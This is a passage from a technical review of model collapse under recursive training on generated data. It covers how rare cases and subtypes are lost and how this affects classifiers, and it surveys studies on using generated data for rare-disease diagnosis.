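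They also show that models can otherwise fail even when the original data stays in the training set. For any n, they construct a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent and the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong. They can also choose a family for which collapse eventually occurs whatever the batch size, and larger batches delay it arbitrarily little. These families are artificial, but they disprove the claim that accumulation always prevents collapse.

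The guarantee is too loose to protect rare cases. It limits how far the model's probability for any event can differ from the true probability, and that limit is also proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constant factors, the limit with 5,000 records is about 0.014, or 14 times the rare condition's probability of 0.1%. n would have to exceed a million before the guarantee ruled out the complete loss of the condition.

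In practice some fresh real data usually arrives, but nobody labels it as real. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, from November 2026, gives an exact criterion for this case when the model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Every round adds a batch of fresh real and generated records, and the learner fits the whole pool. Let $r_t$ be the expected real share of the batch in round t, $b_t$ the size of the batch and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

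$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty.$$

Each term is the fraction of the enlarged pool made up of real records from the latest batch. If all batches are the same size, $b_t/N_{t+1}$ is roughly $1/t$. Because the sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, any constant share of real records in each batch satisfies the criterion, as long as it is above zero. A share that falls like $1/\ln t$ also satisfies it, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not. After a thousand rounds, $1/\ln t$ is about 14% and $1/\sqrt{t}$ is about 3%.

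With no fresh data, the expected squared error of the estimated mean stays between one and two times that of the estimate from the original sample, so the estimated mean does not converge to the truth.

Estimates can converge extremely slowly even when every batch includes some real data. If real records make up more than half of each batch, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, as it would with real data alone. If 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about $10^{15}$ times as much. One simulation started with 20 real records and added batches that were 90% generated. When the pool reached a million records, about 100,000 of them real, the estimate was about as accurate as one from 100 real records alone. Identifying and discarding the generated records would therefore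 have been equivalent to having about a thousand times as much real data.

A test with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 partly agreed with the theory. FID improved from its initial value whenever the batches contained some fresh photographs, though it improved more slowly when they contained fewer. However, when a large share of each batch was generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

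Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, extend the argument to any learner whose error on purely real data falls as a power of the sample size. They show that if a small share r of every batch is fresh real data, the distance from the true distribution after t rounds falls at least as fast as $t^{-r}$. With 10% real data, halving the distance could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

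They also prove that a chain whose real data is biased converges to that bias. If the hospitals that supply new reports lack the test for a rare condition, adding more of their data will make the model omit that condition more consistently. The chain can recover if the bias in the incoming data fades over time.

### One real record per round

Jangjoo and colleagues found that adding a very small, fixed amount of real data in every round can prevent total collapse. They added m outside records to M generated ones in each round and worked out where the chain settles in the long run. In several models, including the Ising model with independent units, one outside record per round was enough to keep the chain from getting stuck. Their simulation of ten million rounds, with 50 generated records and one outside record in each, matched the theory.

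This works even as M grows without limit, which is surprising because one extra record among a million usually makes no noticeable difference in statistics. It matters here because the outside record is the only thing that moves the model toward the truth in an otherwise closed chain.

Outside records correct the chain only weakly. For a Poisson distribution with true mean $\vartheta_0$, the fitted mean keeps fluctuating around $\vartheta_0$, with a long-run variance of $\vartheta_0/2m$, where $m$ is the number of outside records per round. The average of $2m$ real records would have the same variance. With one outside record per round, the chain is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from two real records, even if every training set contains millions.

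### Rare cases in a fixed mix

A similar calculation shows how closely a rare condition's share of the training data matches its true share. Let p be the true share and $q_t$ the share in the training set of round t. Each set has M records, of which m are fresh and real, so a fraction α = (M − m)/M is generated. The learner again copies frequencies exactly and generates records by plain sampling.

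The number of reports of the condition in the next set is then the sum of two independent random counts, one from m draws with probability p and the other from M − m draws with probability $q_t$. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule. The expected share of these reports in the next set is (1 − α)p + α$q_t$, so each round multiplies any deviation from p by α on average, while sampling adds new variation.

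Let V be the variance of $q_t$ once the chain has settled. A fresh record contributes a sampling variance of p(1 − p). A generated record contributes $q_t(1-q_t)$, which averages p(1 − p) − V. In the long run the variance is the same from one round to the next, so

$$V = \alpha^2 V + \frac{p(1-p)-\alpha V}{M}.$$

Since M(1 − α²) equals m(1 + α), the solution is

$$V = \frac{p(1-p)}{m(1+\alpha)+\alpha}.$$

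A sample of k real records gives an error variance of p(1 − p)/k. The mix is therefore as accurate as m(1 + α) + α real records, or about m(1 + α) unless m is very small. With M = 5,000, the mix is as accurate as about 951 real records if 500 of its records are fresh, and about 3 if only one is.

The table applies this to a condition with a true share of 0.1%. The typical error is the standard deviation of the condition's share divided by the true share. Diversity is again the chance that two random records are of different kinds.

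| Fresh real reports, out of 5,000 | Equivalent real sample | Typical error | Training sets without the condition | Diversity kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1,801 | 0.74 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 951 | 1.0 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 100 | 3.2 | 66% | 99% |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 98% | 67% |

With 50 fresh reports per round, the chain keeps 99% of its diversity indefinitely, but two thirds of its training sets contain no report of the condition. With one fresh report per round, it still keeps most of its diversity, but the condition is missing from nearly all of its training sets. A proof that diversity does not shrink to zero is therefore weak evidence that rare cases survive.

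The condition can come back, because a fresh report may include it. With 500 fresh reports per round, one that includes the condition arrives every two rounds on average. But within about 20 rounds, the typical error in the condition's estimated share is as large as its true share. With one fresh report per round, the decline takes thousands of rounds.

The fixed mix also wastes real data, because it uses each batch of real reports once and then discards it, so later models learn from that batch only through generated reports. A developer who adds 500 fresh reports per round will have collected 5,000 after ten rounds. Training on those 5,000 alone would be more accurate than using the mix, which gives only the accuracy of 951 records.

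Accumulation does better in this respect. The share of a condition is an average of zeros and ones, so the sum of 1/n² applies to it too. If every round adds 5,000 generated reports to 5,000 original ones, the share in the long run is about as accurate as an estimate from 3,040 real records. Without fresh data, accumulation cannot add a condition missing from the original archive or correct a share that was wrong from the start.

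All this assumes plain sampling. Suppose instead that generation halves the condition's share each time, as a temperature of 0.9 does at first. In a fixed mix with 10% fresh data, the share then settles at about 18% of its true value, and larger datasets do not raise it. Under accumulation, it falls to 35% of its original value by the tenth model and to 11% by the hundredth. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation at a temperature of 0.3, the average loss did not rise, but a decline of this kind could easily go unnoticed in an average over all tokens.

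### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Real generators do not copy frequencies exactly, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this in a November 2026 study. They used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common class and bags as the rare one. Each training set was a fixed mix of 128 images. After six rounds of retraining, they counted how many generated images a fixed classifier labeled as bags. They also counted the "core" bags, which the classifier scored at least as highly as the median real bag.

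In one experiment, bags made up 20% of the real data, and 72 of the 128 images were fresh. The researchers added random noise to the compressed form of each generated image before reusing it. After six rounds, the classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the core had shrunk to 57% of its share in the real data. Without the noise, the core kept 82% of that share.

The number of bags held up because the noise moved images in both directions. In each round it made enough T-shirts look like bags to raise the share of bags by 2.3 percentage points on average. It also made typical bags less typical, which lowered the core's share by 3.7 points, a loss that a developer monitoring only the number of bags would have missed.

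To predict such losses without running many long chains, the researchers also used a method that retrains a model once from each of many training sets and records how its output changes with the number of rare cases. The method then combines these results with the exact probabilities of the counts in each new set. They counted a chain as a failure if the core fell below half its real share after six rounds. The last column gives the forecast for a model that copies the proportions in its training data.

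| Fresh real images, out of 128 | Noise added | Chains that failed | Forecast | Forecast if models copied proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | no | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | no | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The forecasts were off by about 3 percentage points on average. The method also worked for nine of ten kinds of generator on simple two-dimensional data. It failed for the tenth, a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, because that model's output drifted further with every round, which a single retraining did not reveal.

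Without noise, about twice as many chains failed as the copying model predicts. The calculation for the fixed mix makes the same assumption about copying, so its figures for the X-ray archive are probably too optimistic for a neural network. It is hard to say by how much, because a network trained on 128 images has much less to learn from than one trained on 5,000 reports.

A group that makes up a fifth of the data is also not very rare. In a separate set of 16 experiments without noise, bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the real data, and between 16 and 76 of the 128 images were fresh. In 15 of these experiments, more than a fifth of the chains lost over half of the core within six rounds.

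## 2019 to 2026: how the loss reaches classifiers

Zhang and colleagues counted bags with a classifier that stayed the same in every round. Many developers train the classifier itself on generated data, so whatever the data has lost can affect what the classifier finds. The data may have too few cases of a condition, lack a whole subtype, or contain cases that are too similar. Developers can make up for a shortage of cases by giving the remaining ones more weight, but this does not bring back a missing subtype. A developer who checks only AUROC can miss either problem.

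### A worked example

Suppose a test gives each patient a single number. Among patients without the condition, the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among patients with the condition, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is again 1. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on its training data labels a patient as a case wherever cases outnumber non-cases. If cases make up a share π of the training data, the two are equally common at

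$$x = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

When the condition makes up 5% of the training data, the threshold is 2.47 and the classifier finds about 32% of real cases. If generation has cut that share to 1%, the threshold rises to 3.30 and the classifier finds about 10%. If 5% of real patients have the condition, accuracy falls only from 96.0% to 95.4%.

AUROC is 0.92 for both classifiers, because they rank patients in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line.

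Counting each training case about 5.2 times moves the threshold back to 2.47. The developer needs to know the real share to choose this weight. Weighting adds no new information, so it works well here only because the classifier already has enough cases to learn the shape of both curves.

The training cases can also be too similar, for example with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. If cases and non-cases are equally common in training, sensitivity then falls only slightly, from 84% to 81%. The classifier now also labels patients above 5.15 as healthy, because the narrow curve puts almost no cases there, although nearly every real patient with such a value has the condition. The table combines the two kinds of loss. False alarms are the share of non-cases that the classifier labels as cases.

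| Share of cases in training | Standard deviation of training cases | Values labeled as cases | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | above 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.10 to 5.15 | 81% | 14% |
| 5% | 1 | above 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 2.24 to 4.01 | 38% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1 | above 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.6 | none | 0% | 0% |

At a 5% share, the narrower spread raises sensitivity because more of the training cases lie close to 2, but it also nearly doubles false alarms. At a 1% share, non-cases outnumber the narrow cases at every value, so the classifier never labels anyone as a case. AUROC is still 0.92 in every row.

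A missing subtype is harder to repair. Suppose the test measures two markers. Four fifths of cases have a raised marker A, as above, and the rest have a normal marker A and a raised marker B. If the generated data has lost the marker B subtype, marker B looks the same in training cases and non-cases, so the classifier learns to give it no weight. With equal class shares, the classifier detects 84% of cases of the common subtype but only 16% of cases of the lost one, the same as its false-alarm rate.

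Giving the remaining cases extra weight lowers the threshold on marker A. At a threshold of 0, the classifier flags half of the lost subtype, but it also flags half of all healthy patients. Only correct examples of the lost subtype would teach it to use marker B. AUROC may barely fall, because it averages over all cases. Members of the lost subtype rank no better than chance, but if they make up 2% of cases, they lower the overall AUROC by less than 0.01.

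### Photographs replaced by generated images

*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) reports an early large test of classifiers trained on generated data. Ravuri and Vinyals credit the idea to at least four earlier groups. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs with roughly 1,000 training images per category. They replaced each training image with a generated one from the same category, trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. The number of images per category stayed the same, so a shortage of training images cannot explain any loss of accuracy.

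They compared BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, with VQ-VAE-2, which is based on an autoencoder. BigGAN-deep has a truncation setting, which redraws any input noise beyond a limit. Lowering the limit makes the images look better but vary less. The test set has 50 photographs in each category, so accuracy equals the average sensitivity across categories.

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
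|---|---|---|
| Real | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 15.7% | 14.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 20.8 |

Even with BigGAN-deep at its best setting, the classifier lost about 42% of its accuracy. (The 27.9% in the paper's abstract is the relative fall in top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose true category is among the classifier's five best guesses.) Accuracy fell further, from 42.7% to 5.1%, as truncation made the images less varied. Truncation improves the look of individual images, so the likely cause of this further fall is the loss of variety within categories. The experiment can't show whether whole subtypes went missing or the images just became more alike.

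The loss is far larger than the three percentage points in the bell-curve example. The classifier in that example knows the exact curve for each class and uses a single measurement. An image classifier has to learn from its training images how much a balloon can vary in color, angle and background, so it probably depends much more on the variety of those images.

The average also hides large differences between categories. The classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognized none of the real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas, though accuracy rose slightly for six categories, including red foxes and strawberries. With VQ-VAE-2's images, accuracy didn't fall to zero in any category.

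FID predicted classifier accuracy poorly. VQ-VAE-2's images had an FID more than three times that of the best BigGAN-deep training set, yet a classifier trained on them was much more accurate. Across BigGAN-deep's truncation settings, the correlation between FID and accuracy was only 0.16.

Ravuri and Vinyals got different results when they added generated images to the real ones. Some of the least varied BigGAN-deep sets raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2%, while the other generated sets lowered it. The real photographs presumably supplied the variety, so the quality of the added images mattered more than their variety. Researchers who enlarge rare medical classes with generated images hope for a similar gain.

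All these classifiers learned from a single round of generation, so the losses reflect the weaknesses of individual models, such as mode collapse.

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes a test in which classifiers trained on real images labeled about 50 hand-picked generated images from each generation method. Their recall was between 11% and 45% higher on these images than on matched real ones. This is consistent with generated cases varying less than real ones and being easier to recognize. Hand-picking may explain some of the difference, though, because people who pick good examples tend to choose clear ones.

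### Tables of records

A single round of generation can cause a shortage of cases. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested four generators on card payment records. One, a variational autoencoder called TVAE, reduced the share of fraud from 3.5% to about 0.03% with ordinary sampling. In the bell-curve example, the same fall would cut sensitivity from about 26% to 0.1%.

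Sajja restored the share of fraud records by asking the generator for them specifically, which is possible because fraud has its own label. Restoring the number of cases did not make the generated records reproduce how fraudsters behave. In features such as the time between payments, they still differed from real ones, on average, 24 times as much as two random halves of the real data differed from each other. Sajja's measures do not show whether the generator lost subtypes of fraud or narrowed the spread of values.

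The same study shows another weakness of AUROC. A classifier trained on the output of CTGAN, a GAN for tables, had an AUROC of 0.798 on real payments, compared with 0.903 for one trained on real data. Banks also rely on fixed rules, such as flagging a card with more than three payments in an hour. This rule caught generated fraud about 36 percentage points less often than real fraud. A bank that used the generated records to set its rules could therefore set them badly wrong, even though the classifier's AUROC might look usable.

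Classifiers can also get worse at detecting rare classes when the number of rare cases and the distribution of every variable stay the same. *Measuring the Dependency Gap* (2026) describes a generator that reproduces each column of a table correctly but removes all links between columns, so that age, for example, is no longer related to income or the class label. The F1 score for the minority class combines sensitivity with the share of flagged records that are true cases. Across four datasets, this score was 0.38 to 0.61 lower after training on the unlinked tables than after training on real data. With good generators, the shortfall was 0.011 to 0.046 and was statistically significant on one dataset.

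This is a separate kind of damage. Weighting would not repair it, and remedies that protect each variable on its own have limits against it. In *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained TVAE on its own output. The values of one variable, capital gains, bunched together more in each of three rounds and lost part of their range. Their method stores the observed distribution of every variable, with some noise for privacy, and models the links between variables separately through correlations. The stored distributions protect the spread of each variable, but a rare subtype that depends on an unusual combination of values could still disappear because the method may miss complex links.

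### Classifiers over repeated rounds

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) followed classifiers for up to 40 rounds on four image datasets, each with a task and groups to compare. Two datasets contained digits colored red or green, and the classifier had to decide whether a digit was below five. The other two contained faces. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether a face was labeled "attractive", and the groups were men and women. For FairFace, the task was to predict gender, and the groups were races and ages.

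In one set of experiments, the generator stayed the same and only the labels changed. Each classifier learned from labels that the previous one had assigned to generated images. Accuracy on the digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 rounds. On FairFace, it fell from 57% to chance within ten rounds. On CelebA, it was near chance from the start because the generator had already produced far too many faces of one class.

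Relabelling can remove cases even when every patient stays in the data. In the bell-curve example with a 5% share, the classifier flags only 2.2% of all patients. If its verdicts become the next classifier's labels, the number of patients labelled as cases falls by more than half. If the classifier instead drew each label at random, according to the probability it estimated for that patient, the share would stay at 5% on average. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, similarly found that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

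In the other experiments, Wyllie and colleagues also retrained the generator each round on images from the previous round's generator. The generated images stopped being useful for training a classifier by round 15 for one digit dataset, by round 5 for the other, and between rounds 1 and 5 for the faces. Men, who made up about 42% of the original CelebA images, eventually disappeared from the generated ones.

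The shares of classes and groups do not explain all of this. On FairFace, both shares stayed balanced while the images deteriorated. In the first digit dataset, the images came to resemble an 8 or a blend of all the digits, so one class took over while red and green stayed about equally common. Because labels, shares and image quality changed together, the experiments cannot separate the effect of having too few cases from the effects of missing subtypes or a narrower spread. The groups were also too large to count as rare.

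When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy appeared to be almost 100%. The decline showed up only on real test data. A company that evaluates each new model on labels from its last one could therefore miss the decline.

Their proposed repair, STAR, tries to represent every combination of class and group equally in each batch of training images. It draws about a quarter to a third more images than the batch needs, labels them by class and group, and fills as many of the equal quotas as it can. It then fills any remaining places with random images from the rest of the pool. A developer can apply STAR to the classifier's training data or to the generator's.

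STAR reduced the differences between groups in most experiments where only the labels changed. When the generator also deteriorated, applying STAR to the generator usually worked better than applying it to the classifier, because it acted before the groups disappeared. It failed on FairFace, where the generator produced too few faces of most races to fill the quotas. Resampling, like weighting, can only use what the generator still produces. STAR also reuses scarce images more often, which exposes them to more labeling errors.

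Replacing half of the generated data with real data slowed the decline considerably. However, some of these runs assumed that people whom a model served badly would stop contributing data, so the real data would represent fewer and fewer of them even if its share stayed the same.

### Progress on average

Some recent studies follow performance through rounds of retraining but report averages or general measures of variety. In *Silent Collapse* (2026), Zhipeng Zhang retrained an image classifier for 25 rounds on its own labels, after making them more confident. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose at first and then declined. The entropy of the classifier's predictions, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, began to fall before accuracy did. Falling entropy may therefore give an early warning, but it does not show which classes the classifier is about to miss.

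*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models trained repeatedly on generated biographies. Demographic disparities grew even when perplexity, a measure of average performance, improved. They grew most when models trained repeatedly on their own output. The disparities may reflect a change in each group's share or in how the biographies describe the groups, and the overall result does not separate the two.

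Repeated training can also help rare classes. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) reports that an object detector for driving scenes improved in each of three rounds. Its main score, mean average precision, measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms, averaged over all classes. Simply regenerating the training set, with nearly as many generated frames as real ones, raised this score by 2.08 points over real data alone. But among the three classes with the fewest examples, detection of motorcycles and construction vehicles barely improved, and detection of bicycles got worse.

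The researchers then measured which classes the detector handled badly and generated scenes with more of those objects. Performance improved on all three, and the average rose by another 0.9 to 1.8 points from round 1 to round 3. The method relied on real validation data and on labels for the weak classes, so it offers little protection to a subtype that nobody has labeled. The targeted scenes probably added more examples and more variety, and the results do not show which mattered more.

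### Useful predictors lost before training

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied a loss that occurs before the final model is trained. In genetics and similar fields, a dataset may have thousands of predictors and fewer than a hundred records. Analysts therefore often begin with screening, which ranks the predictors by how strongly each is related to the label and keeps only the top few. If a model supplied the labels, the ranking reflects what that model learned, including its mistakes.

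Their theory uses linear regression with replacement. Each round draws r new records with p predictors, where r is smaller than p, and the current model labels them. Many sets of weights fit these labels perfectly, and the next model uses the smallest weights that do. If the predictors are independent, the average weights after g rounds are

$$\left(\frac{r}{p}\right)^g w_0,$$

where $w_0$ holds the true weights. With 1,000 predictors and 500 records per round, half of the signal remains after one round and about 3% after five. The useful predictors still rank first on average, but their lead becomes too small to detect in a limited sample.

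Eventually, screening becomes no better than picking predictors at random. If five of the 1,000 predictors are useful and the analyst keeps 50, an average of only 0.25 useful predictors survive, and the final model loses 95% of the signal on average. No final model can recover that signal from the 50 that remain. If predictors are correlated, the loss may be smaller, because a surviving predictor can partly replace a lost one. But correlations can also push a useless predictor above a useful one, and a larger sample would then produce the wrong ranking more reliably.

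Zhang and Chen tested this on a gene-expression dataset with 71 records and 4,088 predictors, using three screening methods and 100 random splits into training and test data. Only the labels changed from round to round. To isolate the effect of screening, they chose predictors with the generated labels and then fitted the final model with the real ones. Its error on real test data still rose, so part of the damage came from the choice of predictors. When the final model also learned from generated labels, its errors also included damage from fitting the wrong labels.

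Both remedies they tried helped. One used real labels for half of the records in each round, and the other was accumulation. Accumulation gave the lowest error with all three screening methods when the final model learned from the labels in the pool. It less reliably preserved the choice of predictors when screening used mutual information, a measure that also picks up nonlinear relationships. Their theory adds a condition that analyses of the final model alone do not include. The useful predictors must still rank above enough of the others when judged by the pooled labels, and the pool must be large enough to show the difference.

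The main experiment predicts a quantity instead of a class, though a supplementary one classifies cell types. This loss is also separate from the three in the bell-curve example, because all the original records and their measurements remain available. But screening could still make a small subtype undetectable. In the two-marker example, cases exceed non-cases by an average of 1.6 on marker A but only 0.4 on marker B, so screening is more likely to drop marker B as the labels get worse. Even if the hospital later added real cases of that subtype, a classifier without marker B could not tell them from healthy patients.

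## Up to 2026: generated data as a help for rare diseases

Generated data harms classifiers most when it replaces real data. Researchers who work on rare diseases usually keep every real case, train a generator once and add its output to the classifier's training set, so no later generator learns from the first one's mistakes. This holds only while someone tracks which records are generated. If unmarked generated records enter a hospital's archive, the next generator trained on that archive will learn those mistakes and can pass them on.

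### Few patients and private records

Over 350 million people have a rare disease, but there are about 7,000 such diseases, so one hospital may see only a few patients with any one of them. Finetti, Roncaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research*, put the average time from first symptoms to an accurate diagnosis at six years. Pooling cases from many hospitals would help, but Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, note that American, European and Chinese privacy laws restrict sharing between institutions. Generated records seem to solve both the shortage of cases and the privacy problem, because a hospital can make as many as it likes and, ideally, nobody can trace them to a patient.

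Finetti and colleagues reviewed 118 studies that expanded rare-disease data artificially. Two appeared in 2018 and 27 in the first eight months of 2025. About 70% used images, and most aimed at diagnosis. Roughly half of the methods were ordinary augmentation, such as rotating or recoloring real images, and about a quarter were deep generative models such as GANs.

The quality of this literature is uneven. Only 57% of the papers gave the size of the dataset before or after expansion, and fewer than a third gave both. Most judged the new data only by whether a model improved, and few checked the generated cases themselves. The reviewers found consistent improvements from generative models, but they excluded papers that reported failed attempts, so their finding is weak evidence of how often the approach works.

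### Asking for a rare case

A generator that learns only which images occur will make rare images rarely. A conditional generator also receives a description y of each training image x, such as the diagnosis. The overall distribution then splits into two parts:

$$p(x)=\sum_y p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Here p(y) is how common each diagnosis is, and p(x | y) is what images or reports with that diagnosis look like. The developer can choose p(y) when generating data. From an archive with five reports of a rare condition among 5,000, a conditional generator can produce a set in which half the reports describe that condition. But its estimate of p(x | y) for the condition still comes largely from the original five reports.

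A label is the simplest description to give a generative model. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues gave a diffusion model the diagnosis and, in some runs, the patient's sex or the hospital. They kept each disease as common as in the real data but generated equal numbers of images of men and women.

A text can do the same job. *TRCGL-Net* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text for findings with fewer than 500 real training images. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the text and once without. The usual way to combine the two estimates is

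$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{none}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}}-\epsilon_{\text{none}}).$$

With w = 1, the model follows the text without added emphasis. A larger w exaggerates the features that distinguish images of the described condition from other images. It also usually reduces variety, as does the sampling bias that Alemohammad and colleagues studied.

Developers can also adapt an existing generator to a few examples. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that used about 50 real X-rays of a rare finding to train a small add-on to a diffusion model. A moderate number of generated images improved a classifier's F1 score, and larger numbers brought diminishing returns.

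### What more copies cannot add

Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, warn against generating 1,000 patient records from ten Native American patients, because this assumes that a diverse population is uniform. Suppose a model learns the average of some measurement from ten patients and then generates 1,000 records. The average of those records is about as accurate as the average of 9.9 real patients. Anyone who treats the records as 1,000 independent patients will calculate a margin of error about ten times too small.

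Missing forms of the disease are a worse problem. If one patient in ten has an unusual form, a group of ten patients has a 35% chance of including nobody with it. A generator trained on a group without that form will not produce it except by luck, however many cases it generates.

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the extra weight that generated cases give the rare class from any error the generator introduces. If the classifier is flexible enough to represent the correct ranking of patients, generated cases can reduce random error but cannot otherwise improve the ranking. If the classifier is too simple, the extra weight can correct some ranking errors, but a developer could get the same benefit without a generator by giving more weight to the real cases of the rare class.

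A generator can still help a classifier if it has learned from data the classifier never saw. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a diagnostic model trained on 49,170 published real cases and 104,666 case descriptions that language models wrote based on databases of rare disease symptoms. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the generated cases to measure their effect. For diseases with no real training cases, the generated ones raised diagnostic accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. A model trained on generated cases alone reached 39.1% accuracy overall, compared with 37.6% for one trained on real cases alone.

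These gains are plausible because the databases record what doctors have learned from patients outside the training set. However, nearly 2,000 rare diseases have no case in RaDaR's training data because the databases do not link them to symptoms. Unusual forms of a disease would also be missing if the databases omit them.

### Gains in unfamiliar hospitals

Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether generated images help a classifier on patients unlike those it learned from. The first task was to find breast cancer in images of lymph nodes from five hospitals that stain tissue differently. At a hospital left out of training, a classifier trained with generated images and random color changes was 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than one trained with neither, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on real images with random color changes. The color changes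 therefore account for most of the gain.

For chest X-rays, the team trained both the generator and the classifier on 201,055 images from one collection and tested the classifier on another. Generated images raised the average AUROC for five findings by a relative 5.2% and reduced the difference between men and women by 44.6%. This is cleaner evidence of a benefit because the generator had seen no images from the second collection.

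The largest gains were in dermatology. The team cut the labeled training data to at most 100 images from one sex. Adding generated images then raised sensitivity for three types of skin cancer by 27.3% on American patients and 63.5% on Australian patients. However, the generator had also trained on unlabeled Australian images that the baseline classifier had not seen, so some of the benefit may come from access to more real images.

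None of these tasks concerned a truly rare disease. The results show that generated images can help groups that are underrepresented in the labeled data, especially when the generator can learn from other images of similar patients. Ktena and colleagues list the copying of rare training cases as an unsolved problem and say that generated images cannot replace collecting real ones.

### One image of a rare lesion

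Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training*, present EndoRare, a system that generates images of a rare lesion in the digestive tract from a single example. They first trained a diffusion model on routine endoscopy images, with text that described each lesion's shape, color, pathology and location. For a rare lesion, they left this model unchanged and adjusted a list of numbers until the model could reconstruct the one example from noise. To generate new images, EndoRare combines that list, which represents the lesion's identity, with text that varies its other features.

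Most of the variety therefore comes from common lesions. This is a sensible way to vary the lighting, background and viewing angle, but it gives no information about another form of the rare lesion that looks fundamentally different from the example.

The researchers tested EndoRare on four conditions: calcifying fibrous tumor, juvenile polyposis, familial adenomatous polyposis and Peutz-Jeghers syndrome. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most cases with few false alarms. This area averaged 0.708 with EndoRare's images and 0.612 with the best competing generator's. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the classifier found 98.8% of the lesions, 8.8 percentage points more than with ordinary augmentation. But if one examination in 1,000 shows such a lesion, that rate means about 200 false alarms for each real case.

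Yu and colleagues also tested five novice endoscopists. The novices first studied one real image of each lesion and took a test. They then studied generated images and retook the test with the same pictures.

| | Lesions found before | Lesions found after |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile polyposis | 5% | 70% |
| Calcifying fibrous tumor | 10% | 100% |
| Familial adenomatous polyposis | 100% | 100% |
| Peutz-Jeghers syndrome | 95% | 100% |

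The gains are large, but the test was small. Each novice's score changes in steps of 25 percentage points, which implies about four images of each lesion. Finding four out of four is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40%. There was also no control group that studied other material between the two tests, such as more real images or a written description, so practice with the test may explain some of the improvement.

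### Averages that rise while some diseases lose

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, tried to recognize ten genetic disorders from patients' faces. They added as many as 1,727 generated faces to 1,289 real ones and tested on 558 real images of other patients. The overall accuracy of one model, which also uses clinical notes, rose from 68.8% to 74.3%, but it got worse at recognizing three of the ten disorders.

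A second model, which uses only photographs, improved by about one percentage point at best. The changes for its four rarest disorders, with all the generated faces added, varied widely:

| Disorder | Real training images | Test images | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22q11.2 deletion | 41 | 19 | +17.5 points |
| Nicolaides-Baraitser | 68 | 29 | −2.3 points |
| Smith-Magenis | 71 | 31 | −4.3 points |
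| Rubinstein-Taybi | 81 | 35 | −5.7 points |

The rarest disorder gained the most accuracy and the next three rarest lost accuracy, so rarity alone does not predict which disorders benefit. All four changes could be due to chance, since 17.5 points amounts to about three of the 19 test images. Liao and colleagues also used the test images to choose the best version of each model, which inflates the accuracies. They could not rule out that the face generator's training data included some of the test patients.

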